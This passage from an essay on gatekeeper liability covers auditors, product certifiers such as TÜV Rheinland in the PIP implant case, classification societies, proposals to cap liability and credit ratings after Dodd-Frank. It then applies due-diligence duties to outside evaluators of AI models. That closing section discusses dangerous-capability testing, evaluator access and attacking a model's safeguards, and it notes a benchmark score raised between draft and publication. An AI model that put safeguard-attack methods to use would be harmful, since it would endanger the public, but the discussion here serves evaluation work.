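The invented chain of shops shows how these rules differ. Suppose its accountant carelessly approves accounts that report a loss as a profit. The chain has told the accountant that it will use the report to borrow $5 million from Northern Bank, but the accountant never speaks to the bank. The chain also sends copies to a shopfitter and its shareholders, and then fails. The table shows how each party would probably fare in a negligence claim against the accountant.

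| Who relied on the report | New York | Section 552, as California applies it | New Jersey's 1983 rule | England after *Caparo* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Bank, which makes the loan | No, without some conduct linking the accountant to the bank | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an effective disclaimer applies |
| Southern Bank, which makes the same loan in Northern's place | No | Yes, unless the accountant had agreed to a report for Northern alone | Yes | Doubtful, because the accountant expected Northern to rely on it |
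| The shopfitter, which does $300,000 of work on credit | No | Probably not, because this is a different transaction | Yes | No |
| A shareholder who buys more shares | No | No | Doubtful, because the chain may not have sent the report for that purpose | No |

The quality of the audit is the same in every row, but under most of these rules the accountant's exposure depends heavily on what the client said before the audit began. In New York, a single meeting with Northern's loan officer could change the result, though an unsolicited phone call from the bank would not be enough.

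### Securities fraud and the people who only help

Investors who cannot sue for negligence may still be able to sue for fraud. Under Rule 10b-5 they must prove scienter, a requirement the US Supreme Court set in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), a case against accountants. The head of a small brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into accounts that did not exist, and he hid the scheme by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers argued that a competent auditor would have noticed this odd mail rule and asked about it. The Court held that carelessness was not enough to support a claim under Rule 10b-5.

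In *Central Bank v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the Court later held by five votes to four that private investors cannot sue someone for aiding and abetting a violation of the statute behind Rule 10b-5. This restricted claims against people who help with a fraud but do not make the false statement. The defendant was a bank acting as trustee for bondholders. It had received warnings that the land securing the bonds might be worth less than an appraisal suggested, but it agreed to postpone an independent review until after a new bond issue. The issuer then defaulted. In 1995, Congress gave the SEC power to bring aiding and abetting cases but did not restore the investors' claim.

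In *Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008), two suppliers took part in sham deals that let Charter, a cable company, inflate its revenue. Charter overpaid them for cable boxes, and they returned the money by buying advertising from Charter. Investors who had relied on Charter's accounts lost their claim against the suppliers because they could not have relied on deals they had never heard of.

*Janus v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) narrowed who counts as "making" a statement. An investment adviser had allegedly helped write misleading prospectuses for its legally separate funds. The Court held that a statement is made only by the person with ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether to publish it. It compared the adviser to a speechwriter, whose words belong to the politician who delivers them.

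In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Court restored some of the liability that *Janus* had ruled out. Francis Lorenzo, a banker, had emailed investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets, although he knew its assets were worth far less. His boss had supplied the text, so Lorenzo was not its maker under *Janus*. He was still liable, because knowingly sending out a false statement with intent to defraud can itself be a fraudulent scheme. The SEC brought that case. A private investor bringing a similar one would also have to prove reliance and loss.

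An auditor that signs an opinion is the maker of that opinion and can be liable to investors if it knew the opinion was false. If the auditor instead quietly helps draft a misleading announcement that the client publishes under its own name, private investors will find it much harder to sue the auditor.

Investors can also sue under section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers false statements in documents filed with the SEC. They do not have to prove fraud, but they must show that they relied on the statement and that it affected the price. An accountant avoids liability by proving that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false.

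### When a careless check injures someone

Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability applied much less when a product injured its user. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), his court had already held that a carmaker could owe a duty to a driver who had no contract with it. In *Ultramares* he contrasted the "physical force" of such a product with the circulation of a thought. Lord Bridge similarly distinguished injury to people or property from purely financial loss. An inspection is a difficult case because it produces words, but people may be injured if those words are wrong.

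Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts addresses part of this problem. It applies to anyone who undertakes a service for someone else, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. If the service is done carelessly and physical harm results, the injured person can sue in any one of three situations. The section could apply, for example, when a building's owner hires a firm to inspect the lift and a visitor is hurt when it falls.

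A lift inspector can be liable to an injured visitor if its carelessness increased the danger, such as by damaging the brake during a test. It can also be liable if it took over a duty that the owner owed to visitors, such as keeping the lift safe, or if somebody's reliance on the inspection led to the accident. For example, the owner might have read a clean report and cancelled a repair. The owner's reliance is enough, even if the visitor never knew the report existed. This is far more generous to claimants than the rules on financial loss.

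The injured person must still prove that a careful inspection would have prevented the harm. Many courts also read the second situation narrowly, holding that an inspector who only supplements the owner's own safety work has not taken over the owner's duty.

A seal of approval can create liability in a different way, because customers rely on it directly. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman bought shoes that *Good Housekeeping* magazine had advertised with its seal, slipped on her kitchen floor and was injured. The magazine told readers it made sure that the products it advertised were good. She alleged that it had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the publisher, Hearst, for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit, to encourage people to buy them.

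The court in *Hanberry* refused to apply strict liability because the seal implied at most that Hearst had examined samples and found the design and materials satisfactory. If a factory mishap had made this particular pair of shoes faulty, careful testing of samples would not have revealed it. The court decided only that the negligence claim could go ahead, not whether Hearst had been careless.

### The PIP breast implants

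Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received the implants before French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. PIP collapsed, and its founder later went to prison.

PIP needed a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU safety rules, to sell the implants in Europe. It chose and hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, an organisation accredited to assess products under EU law. TÜV Rheinland examined the implants' design documents and PIP's quality control system. It visited the factory eight times over about ten years, always by appointment. It did not test the finished implants or inspect PIP's business records.

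A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. As Langenbucher recounts, she argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV which silicone PIP was really buying. BarChris's underwriters had faced a similar complaint that they trusted what the company told them when its own papers would have shown the truth.

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, referred *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* to the EU Court of Justice. In 2017, the EU Court ruled that the directive on medical devices gave a notified body no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all necessary steps to investigate, a duty that resembles the red flag rule for underwriters. The EU Court also accepted that the notified body's duties exist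 to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether a patient could claim damages.

The German and French courts decided differently. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, finding that TÜV Rheinland had been entitled to rely on PIP's documents. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2013. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The French approach allowed thousands of women to seek compensation for work that German judges had found adequate.

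Langenbucher concludes that a certifier's liability depends heavily on doctrinal details and legal culture. In PIP, the disagreement was largely about how much checking the certifier had to do. If a certifier only has to meet the directive's minimum, one that does so has done nothing wrong, even if one look at the invoices would have uncovered the fraud. French courts applied their general law of fault, which let them ask whether the certifier had been diligent enough.

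German law has since become more open to patients' claims. In 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof confirmed that patients cannot sue a notified body under its contract with the manufacturer, but held that they may have a claim in tort, depending on the facts. In the same year the EU Court held that the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality did not help a German patient claim on PIP's French insurance policy, which covered only harm in France. With PIP insolvent and no claim on its insurer, such a patient had few defendants left besides the certifier.

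The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017, now also requires the certifiers known as notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. A certifier that makes only announced visits, as TÜV Rheinland did, will break an explicit rule, so even a court that looks only at the written requirements could find it at fault.

### Ships, fees and the loss of the Nicholas H

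Shipowners pay classification societies to inspect their ships and certify that the ships meet the societies' technical standards. Insurers usually want to see the certificate, and many governments also let the societies inspect on their behalf. A society therefore resembles a notified body, but courts in New York and London have given societies much more protection from liability than French courts gave TÜV Rheinland.

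In 1984, soon after the American Bureau of Shipping had certified it, the cruise ship *Sundancer* hit a rock off British Columbia and sank. The owner sued the bureau for $264 million, alleging that it had missed defects that caused the sinking. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim. It reasoned that a certificate is not a guarantee to the owner, who remains responsible for the ship's condition. The court also doubted that either side had meant the bureau to take on a $264 million risk for a fee of about $85,000.

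The owner had hired the society and could have negotiated over risk, but the claimants in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995) had not hired the society they sued. The *Nicholas H* was carrying their lead and zinc when its hull cracked, and it anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the Japanese classification society NKK first called for permanent repairs, but then let the ship sail after temporary welding. It sank within days. International rules limited what the shipowner had to pay, so the cargo owners sued NKK for the rest of their loss, about $5.7 million.

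The House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless but held, by four votes to one, that the classification society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. International conventions already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who insured themselves on that basis. Allowing claims against the society would have upset that arrangement and added another layer of insurance. The majority also noted that classification societies work for the safety of lives and ships at sea, and feared that the threat of lawsuits would make them more defensive. Lord Lloyd dissented. He saw an ordinary case of physical damage, in which the surveyor had dealt with a known danger to a particular cargo and the ship would not have sailed without the surveyor's approval.

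### The facts that matter most

In claims for financial loss, it matters most whether the defendant knew who would rely on the work. The bean weighers and the surveyor in *Smith v Eric S Bush* knew who would use their work and for what purchase, so unlike the auditors in *Ultramares*, they could estimate the cost of a mistake. This knowledge matters less when someone is physically injured. A visitor injured in a falling lift also belongs to an indefinite class of people, but section 324A still allows the claim.

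A claim against a certifier can fail even when the harm is physical, as the claim by the owners of cargo lost on the *Nicholas H* did. But those owners were insured businesses that had lost property, and Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, did not treat their case as equivalent to one about injured people. It would be harder to tell a patient with a faulty implant that she should have negotiated better terms or insured herself.

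Control over the product is a less reliable guide. The California Supreme Court contrasted manufacturers, who design and make what they sell, with auditors, who give an opinion on someone else's accounts. But Hearst and TÜV Rheinland controlled the approval of the shoes and the implants, which other companies made. Power to stop the harm strengthens a claim but does not decide it. In Lord Lloyd's view, NKK's surveyor had practical power over whether the ship sailed, yet the majority still protected NKK.

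The fee matters mainly as evidence of how much risk the parties expected the certifier to accept. That reasoning fits *Sundance*, where the owner had agreed to the price. It is weaker against an injured stranger, who had no say in the fee and may not have known about the inspection. The surveyor in *Smith v Eric S Bush* earned little compared with the price of a house, but the possible loss was limited to one modest home and professional insurance could cover it. When hundreds of thousands of people use a certified product, the certifier's possible loss has no such limit, even if each of them has a good claim.

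## How strict liability, negligence and caps change what a gatekeeper does

A certifier that could owe far more than its fee may check more carefully, charge more or turn the work down. Its response depends partly on the liability rule and partly on how much money it has to lose.

### The choice of care

Economists treat a gatekeeper's diligence as a cost that it weighs against what it may later have to pay. Let x be the amount of care it takes. Care costs c(x), which rises with x, while p(x), the chance of missing a defect, falls. If the gatekeeper must pay L when it misses one, it chooses the x that minimises

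c(x) + p(x)·L

It therefore keeps checking as long as another dollar of checking saves it more than a dollar of expected damages. If L equals the full harm from a miss, the level of care that minimizes the gatekeeper's total cost is also the best for society. If L is smaller, the gatekeeper stops checking too early.

Suppose a certifier can choose between two checks, using invented numbers. A basic check costs $0.2 million and leaves a 10 percent chance that a dangerous defect gets through. A deep check costs $1 million and leaves a 4 percent chance. A miss causes $100 million of harm. Including expected harm, the basic check costs society $10.2 million and the deep check costs $5 million. Society should prefer the deep check because spending an extra $0.8 million on checking prevents $6 million of expected harm.

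A certifier that could pay the full $100 million would choose the deep check under either rule. Under strict liability it pays for every miss, so it faces the same costs as society, $10.2 million with the basic check and $5 million with the deep one. Under negligence, if courts regard the deep check as reasonable care and the basic one as careless, the deep check costs the certifier only $1 million, because it owes nothing for the defects that a careful check misses. The victims bear the $4 million of expected harm from those defects.

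### Gatekeepers with little to lose

Now suppose the certifier has only $5 million left after paying for the check, so that is the most it can lose even if a court orders it to pay $100 million. The basic check costs it $0.2 million plus a 10 percent chance of losing $5 million, or $0.7 million on average. The deep check would cost it an average of $1.2 million under strict liability and $1 million under negligence. The certifier therefore chooses the basic check under both rules, even though this costs society an average of $5.2 million more.

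| What the certifier can pay | Its expected cost with the basic check, under either rule | With the deep check, strict liability | With the deep check, negligence | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $0.7m | $1.2m | $1.0m | Basic under both rules |
| $10m | $1.2m | $1.4m | $1.0m | Basic under strict liability, deep under negligence |
| $15m | $1.7m | $1.6m | $1.0m | Deep under both rules |
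| $100m | $10.2m | $5.0m | $1.0m | Deep under both rules |

The certifier switches to the deep check at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, the deep check removes the whole 10 percent chance of losing its assets, so it is worth the extra $0.8 million once the certifier has more than $8 million. Under strict liability, the certifier still pays in the 4 percent of cases where the deep check fails. The check therefore reduces its chance of losing everything by only six percentage points, and is worth the extra money only if the certifier has more than about $13.3 million. A certifier with assets between those two figures does the deep check under negligence but not under strict liability, even though negligence sounds more lenient.

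This advantage depends on courts getting the facts right. If victims of a careless check could prove negligence only half the time, the basic check would carry a 5 percent chance of ruin instead of 10 percent, and the certifier would not switch until it had $16 million. Courts may also set the standard too low. If they accept the basic check as reasonable because everyone in the trade does it, even a very rich certifier has no legal reason to do more. This could happen, because the judge in BarChris measured the accountant against its own profession's standards.

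Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide what reasonable care would have been, and Langenbucher lists this among the main arguments for it. She also sets out the objections. The public may expect an auditor to catch every error, though it has neither the mandate nor the investigative powers to do so. Accounting rules leave much to managers' discretion, so managers can sometimes prevent a false statement at lower cost than the auditor can. An auditor that fears financial ruin may also push its clients to spend more on compliance than it is worth.

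A cap on damages has the same effect as limited assets. If the law limited every certifier's liability to $5 million, a certifier with billions would behave like the poor one in the table's first row. Requiring certifiers to carry insurance would get more money to victims, but it would make certifiers more careful only if insurers inspected their work, charged careless certifiers higher premiums, or made certifiers pay part of each claim.

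### When honest clients leave

A gatekeeper can also pass its expected damages on to clients through its fee. If it cannot tell which clients are dishonest and charge them more, it has to charge everyone according to the average risk, and honest clients pay for other people's fraud. In *Gatekeeper Liability*, Hamdani (2003) weighed this harm to the market against the better incentives that liability gives gatekeepers.

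In another invented market, 90 clients are honest and 10 are dishonest. Each check costs $1 million. Under strict liability, the gatekeeper expects to pay $10 million in damages for each dishonest client and nothing for the honest ones. Its expected damages total $100 million, or $1 million for each of its 100 clients, so it must charge every client $2 million to cover the check and the damages.

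For 40 of the honest clients, a certificate is worth only $1.5 million, so they don't buy one. The gatekeeper must then spread the same $100 million over 60 clients, and the fee rises to about $2.7 million. The other 50 honest clients value the certificate at $2.5 million, so they leave too. Honest clients leave first because they gain only the ordinary value of a certificate, while dishonest clients also expect to profit from the fraud. Once only the ten dishonest clients are left, the fee is $11 million. They will stay if the fraud is worth more than that to them. Otherwise, nobody will buy a certificate.

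According to Langenbucher, Hamdani identified both of these outcomes and a third, in which liability does not affect who takes part. That would happen here if every honest client valued the certificate at more than $2 million. They would all stay, though each would pay $1 million towards the cost of other clients' fraud.

If courts applied a negligence rule accurately, a careful gatekeeper would owe nothing and could charge every client $1 million. All the honest clients would stay, but the victims of the ten dishonest ones would receive no compensation. Langenbucher notes that Hamdani regarded negligence as the best rule if regulators are perfectly informed.

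The problem is smaller if gatekeepers can sort their clients by risk, even roughly. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, argues that accountants who cannot detect a fraud can often detect signs of one, and can then raise the fee or limit their exposure. His example is HealthSouth, an American healthcare company whose auditor, Ernst & Young, received warnings about a scheme to overstate profits nearly a year before it came to light. The audit partners could not confirm the warnings, but the warnings should still have affected the firm's estimate of what the client might cost it.

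### Two ways to limit strict liability

Partnoy and Coffee both doubted that reputation was enough, and both thought that litigation over gatekeepers' diligence cost too much. Each proposed strict liability with a limit, which would make the gatekeeper something like an insurer of its client's statements, but they disagreed about how to set the limit.

Under Partnoy's original 2001 proposal, a gatekeeper would automatically pay part of any securities fraud settlement or judgment the company paid to investors, with no due diligence defence. Before the sale, the gatekeeper would agree to a percentage, say 10 percent, and disclose it to investors. The law would set a minimum, perhaps the gatekeeper's fee or between 1 and 5 percent of the damages. The gatekeeper would be liable only for matters within its role, so the company's lawyers would not normally pay for errors in the audited accounts.

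Partnoy wanted to abolish the due diligence defence because gatekeepers spend heavily on a record of their diligence, and the parties then spend more arguing about whether it was good enough. He cites Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the accounting software and keeping a second set of books. That fraud would have been very expensive to find, so a long trial about how hard the auditors had looked would have done society little good. Under his rule, the auditors would pay their percentage without such a trial.

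Coffee would instead cap the gatekeeper's liability at a multiple, such as ten, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. At that multiple, a gatekeeper that earned $2 million a year from a client could owe up to $20 million, whether the investors lost $50 million or $5 billion. Coffee left lawyers out of the scheme.

Coffee raised several objections to letting gatekeepers choose a percentage by contract, and Partnoy answered them in 2004. Only four big accounting firms remained, and Coffee doubted that they would compete to accept more liability than the legal minimum. Partnoy replied that smaller firms could win clients by offering a higher percentage, and that investors would see the figure because companies would have to publish it. Coffee also feared that investors would ignore the percentage during a boom. Partnoy thought that one number was easier to notice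 than a footnote in the accounts, and that a rule could be worth having even if it worked only in calmer times.

Partnoy took more seriously the objection that managers might prefer a gatekeeper with a low percentage because such a gatekeeper would be easier to persuade to accept risky accounting. His answer was that the law would set a minimum percentage. This only partly meets the objection, since a gatekeeper could still agree to the minimum in return for a generous fee.

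Coffee worried mainly that liability would bankrupt auditors. If a fraud cut a company's market value by $50 billion and its auditor owed 10 percent of the loss, the bill would be $5 billion. Partnoy pointed out that companies usually pay investors far less than the fall in market value. Settlements had recently averaged about $15 million to $25 million, and the largest until then, over fraud at Cendant, was $3.5 billion. An auditor responsible for 5 percent would owe $175 million of the Cendant settlement, or about $305 million of the later WorldCom settlements. Both are large sums for an auditor, but far less than $5 billion.

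Partnoy had his own objections to Coffee's cap. An auditor and its client might argue over whether "revenue" included consulting fees, and the auditor would have a reason to keep the figure low. Charging a suspicious client more would also increase the auditor's own liability, which would discourage pricing that could protect honest clients. And a cap tied to fees takes no account of the size of the fraud. Partnoy was right that once losses exceed the cap, the auditor has no further financial reason to prevent larger ones. But he overstated the problem when he wrote that an auditor would owe the same multiple whether the harm was $100 or $100 million. If the multiple is only a cap, an auditor whose mistake caused $100 of harm owes $100.

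Neither limit guarantees that a gatekeeper will take enough care. In the example of the two checks, the certifier would choose the deep check under strict liability only if it risked paying more than $13.3 million. Five percent of the $100 million harm is $5 million and 10 percent is $10 million, so both are too low. One study that Partnoy cites put the average annual audit fee at $1.3 million. Ten times that is $13 million, which is also slightly too low. A gatekeeper with a valuable reputation might do the deep check anyway.

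Langenbucher reports that neither American nor German law holds auditors in financial markets strictly liable to outsiders, and she argues against extending the idea to AI. After the accounting fraud at the German payments company Wirecard, Germany raised the caps on an auditor's liability to its client and removed them for gross negligence, but it did not give investors their own claim against the auditor.

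### The rating agencies refuse to be experts

Congress ran something close to an experiment with gatekeeper liability when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law on July 21, 2010. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, usually for a fee from the borrower. Before the financial crisis, they gave high grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later defaulted. The Act repealed SEC Rule 436(g), which had protected the agencies from expert liability under Section 11 when a company quoted their ratings in an offering document.

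Section 11 applies only to experts who have consented to be named, so the rating agencies refused consent. Most bond sellers could carry on without quoting the agencies, but this was a problem for sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, such as car loans. If a sale depended on the bonds getting a certain rating, SEC rules required the offering document to disclose it. The sellers now needed consent that no big agency would give.

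According to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*, Ford's lending arm reportedly withdrew a planned $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans on the day the Act became law, after Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, had all refused to let public offering documents include their ratings. An analyst at the bank RBS told Marketplace's *Big three rating agencies prohibit use of their bond ratings* (2010) that the effect so far was "to shut down the pipeline for public issuance."

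The SEC gave way within a day, when the head of its division that oversees offerings announced that issuers could leave ratings out of their documents for six months (Cross, 2010, *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*). In a "no-action" letter to Ford, SEC staff promised not to recommend enforcement against issuers that omitted the ratings. Ford went ahead with its sale. In November the SEC extended the relief indefinitely (Orrick, *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit “No Action” Letter*).

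The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected in March 2011 that the letters undermined Congress, which had repealed the exemption because it expected the agencies to become liable. Jerome Fons, who was helping to start a competing agency, Kroll, told Marketplace that the established agencies were overreacting and that his firm saw the change as a step towards accountability. Another analyst accused the established agencies of holding the bond market hostage.

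The Act did not impose strict liability, since an agency named as an expert would still have had the due diligence defence, as an accountant does. The agencies' refusal is therefore not evidence that strict liability drives gatekeepers away. It does show that a gatekeeper can easily escape liability that depends on its consent, at least when the market cannot function without that gatekeeper and its main competitors refuse too. The agencies went on rating bonds and investors went on using the ratings, but the sellers stopped quoting them in the documents that carried liability.

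### Ratings after the Act

Other parts of the Act did increase the agencies' legal risk, and agencies could not avoid those parts by withholding consent. Courts had often treated ratings as opinions protected by the constitutional right to free speech, so investors had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Act let investors proceed with a Rule 10b-5 case by showing that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. It also made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies, and let the SEC suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings proved inaccurate.

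More liability might lead agencies to investigate more thoroughly, but it might also lead them to give lower ratings regardless of what they find, because investors rarely sue over a rating that was too low. The model of care omits this possibility because it counts only missed defects, which a gatekeeper can avoid by condemning everything. An AI evaluator would have the same incentive if it were liable for false reassurance but never for false alarms.

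Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, tested the two possibilities on the bonds of non-financial American companies. They collected 26,625 rating announcements by Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch from January 2006 to May 2012, about 8,000 of them after the Act. The average rating rose after the Act, but companies' finances had also improved, so the researchers compared ratings while holding constant measures such as debt, profits and share-price volatility.

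On that basis, ratings became harsher. The odds that a bond received a speculative grade, the label for riskier debt, were 1.19 times higher after the Act. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a speculative grade on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times higher. Investors also seemed to learn less from downgrades. A bond's price fell by an average of 1.02 percent around a downgrade before the Act and 0.65 percent afterwards. The company's shares fell by 2.46 percent before and 1.25 percent after, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

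The researchers then used Fitch's market share to test whether the agencies were protecting their reputations. Earlier work had found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave more generous ratings in industries where Fitch competed strongly. Where Fitch was weak, the two larger agencies expected higher future profits and so had more to lose from a scandal. Ratings became harsher mainly in the industries where Fitch was weak. The odds of a speculative grade there rose 2.27 times, and the odds of a false warning rose about eight times.

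Dimitrov and colleagues also tried to rule out the economic recovery as the cause. Their results held when they controlled for economic growth and stock prices. They found no similar loss of information in downgrades after the 2001 recession. The effect on ratings also grew when they moved the start of the "after" period from July 2009, when the bill first appeared, to December 2009 and then to July 2010, when it became law.

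Even so, their measure of false warnings is weak. Even risky bonds rarely default within a year, so the measure counts nearly every speculative grade as a mistake. Using a two-year period did not change the result, but it only partly solves the problem. Congress cared most about a different error, which was giving an investment grade, the label for safer debt, to a bond that soon defaults. The study could not test whether the Act reduced this error, because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment grade. The sample also left out the mortgage-backed securities that had caused the scandal.

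*The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2015, revised 2018) challenges the finding about downgrades more directly. It examines rating changes from 2003 to 2014 and separates the years before the financial crisis from the crisis itself. For non-financial companies, the kind in the earlier study, a downgrade lowered bond prices by 0.70 percent before the crisis and by 1.10 percent after the Act, so downgrades had become more informative. For financial companies, whose risks are harder to assess, the fall shrank from 0.45 to 0.24 percent.

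The choice of comparison period probably explains much of the disagreement. Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis, when price reactions were largest, in their "before" period, so some decline afterwards was likely even without the Act. Jankowitsch and colleagues also criticise the earlier study for following ratings for only two years after the Act, because many of its rules took effect later. But by the end of their own longer period, regulators had removed many rules that relied on ratings, which may have improved ratings independently of liability.

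Another change in the same Act may have made downgrades less useful. Companies had been allowed to share information with rating agencies without making it public, but the SEC ended that exemption in October 2010. Companies then gave the agencies less bad news in private, and downgrades became less timely, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017). Even a careful agency will give investors less new information in a downgrade if it hears the bad news late.

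Not all ratings became harsher after the Dodd-Frank Act. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of American state governments were higher and more stable afterwards, with fewer downgrades. States differ from companies in many ways, but a general fear of lawsuits should have affected their ratings too.

The evidence that agencies became more cautious about raising ratings than lowering them is better than the evidence that ratings became less informative overall. Jankowitsch and colleagues, who disagree with the earlier study about downgrades, found that markets anticipated upgrades more after the Act. They take this as a sign that agencies had become reluctant to raise ratings, perhaps because lawsuits usually follow ratings that are too high.

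Such caution can harm the companies that agencies rate. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) compared low-rated companies, for which another downgrade would be expensive, with similar unrated companies. After the Act, the low-rated companies borrowed and invested significantly less than the unrated ones.

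## What a duty of due diligence would require of an AI evaluator

An underwriter questions the company, reads its documents, follows up anything odd and repeats the main checks just before the sale. An AI evaluator with a similar duty could work in nearly the same order. It would list the developer's claims, pick out the material ones, get access, test the model, pursue red flags, decide what to take on trust, recheck the final version and report what it had and had not done. Evaluators already do some of this routinely, but the rest needs more time, deeper access or more settled standards than they usually have.

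Suppose a developer, Calder, plans to release a model called Heron in three weeks. It has asked an outside evaluator to check the biology section of its draft system card.

### Which claims to check

The evaluator first splits the draft into separate statements, because one sentence can mix a fact with a forecast. Some statements are easier to check than others. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI states that it encrypts checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, and an engineer could demonstrate that to a visitor. OpenAI also states that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, which is harder to check. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can meet the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and two competent evaluators could disagree about how many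 systems count as "many."

Heron's draft system card makes five claims that the evaluator might consider.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What the evaluator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Heron refused all 300 dangerous biology requests in Calder's own test | Fact | The requests, the replies and the grading |
| Calder tested the version it will release | Fact | A way to match the two versions |
| Calder's safety committee reviewed the results and approved the release, as company policy requires | Procedure | The policy, the minutes and their dates |
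| Heron gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon | Judgement and prediction | Tests with and without safeguards, and a definition of "meaningful" |
| Heron solves 83 percent of the problems in a coding test | Fact | The results, if anyone relying on the report cares about coding |

An evaluator would need to check even a plain number against the results behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, was 98.6 percent in a draft announcement and 99.99 percent in the published version. OpenAI replied that it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. The benchmark's creators measured 99.9 percent when the model had particularly powerful software tools and 63 percent when it had their standard set. An evaluator who confirmed the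 higher score without mentioning the tools would have made a true but misleading statement.

The evaluator then decides which claims are material, which depends on who will rely on them. A software company choosing a coding assistant cares about the coding score, while a health ministry cares about the biology claims. Omissions can be material too. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor checks the most visible model and misses a riskier one. For example, Calder's staff might use a version of Heron without safety filters, or a partner might have an early copy. How far people can rely on a claim can also depend on security. If thieves could copy Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the model, they could run it without the filters, so a true claim about refusals would not reassure anyone who knew of this risk.

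### Access and time

Calder offers the evaluator six working days of black-box access, which lets it send Heron requests and read the replies but not see the model's internals. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access shows all of the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability or overstate one. For example, an evaluator who can see a model's internal activity can attack its safeguards more effectively than one who can only send requests.

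Developers have reasons to limit access. An outsider can use those word probabilities to work out parts of a model's secret design, and a leaked copy of the model without safeguards would be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire. Newer technical methods are less ready. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both the model and the test, but the trial covered only small systems that no customer used.

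Time is often the tighter limit. Charnock and colleagues report that the British institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. It had four days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, WFAE reported, and it reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told the same reporters that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

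A court judging an evaluator's diligence would probably take such limits into account, as it may for an underwriter. But a short window, though it explains why the evaluator learned little, does not justify a conclusion that would have needed a month's work. SecureBio has a sensible rule of stating in its public report when it considers its access insufficient to assess something relevant. Where a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would go further and have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards already provide. If Calder will not hand over the replies from its own test, the evaluator should not write that it found no reason to doubt them.

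The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information corresponds to the code's "best practice", and that higher standards require more. This is their own interpretation, so an evaluator could not safely rely on it in court.

### Testing the model

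Before trusting a clean result, an evaluator has to know that the test could have detected a problem. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill or because a software tool crashed. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which applies to tests submitted to the institute, therefore requires evidence that a person or a leading model can complete at least one sample of the task. The submitter must also read the logs of a run for technical faults. These checks take little effort, so an evaluator who skipped them would be hard to defend.

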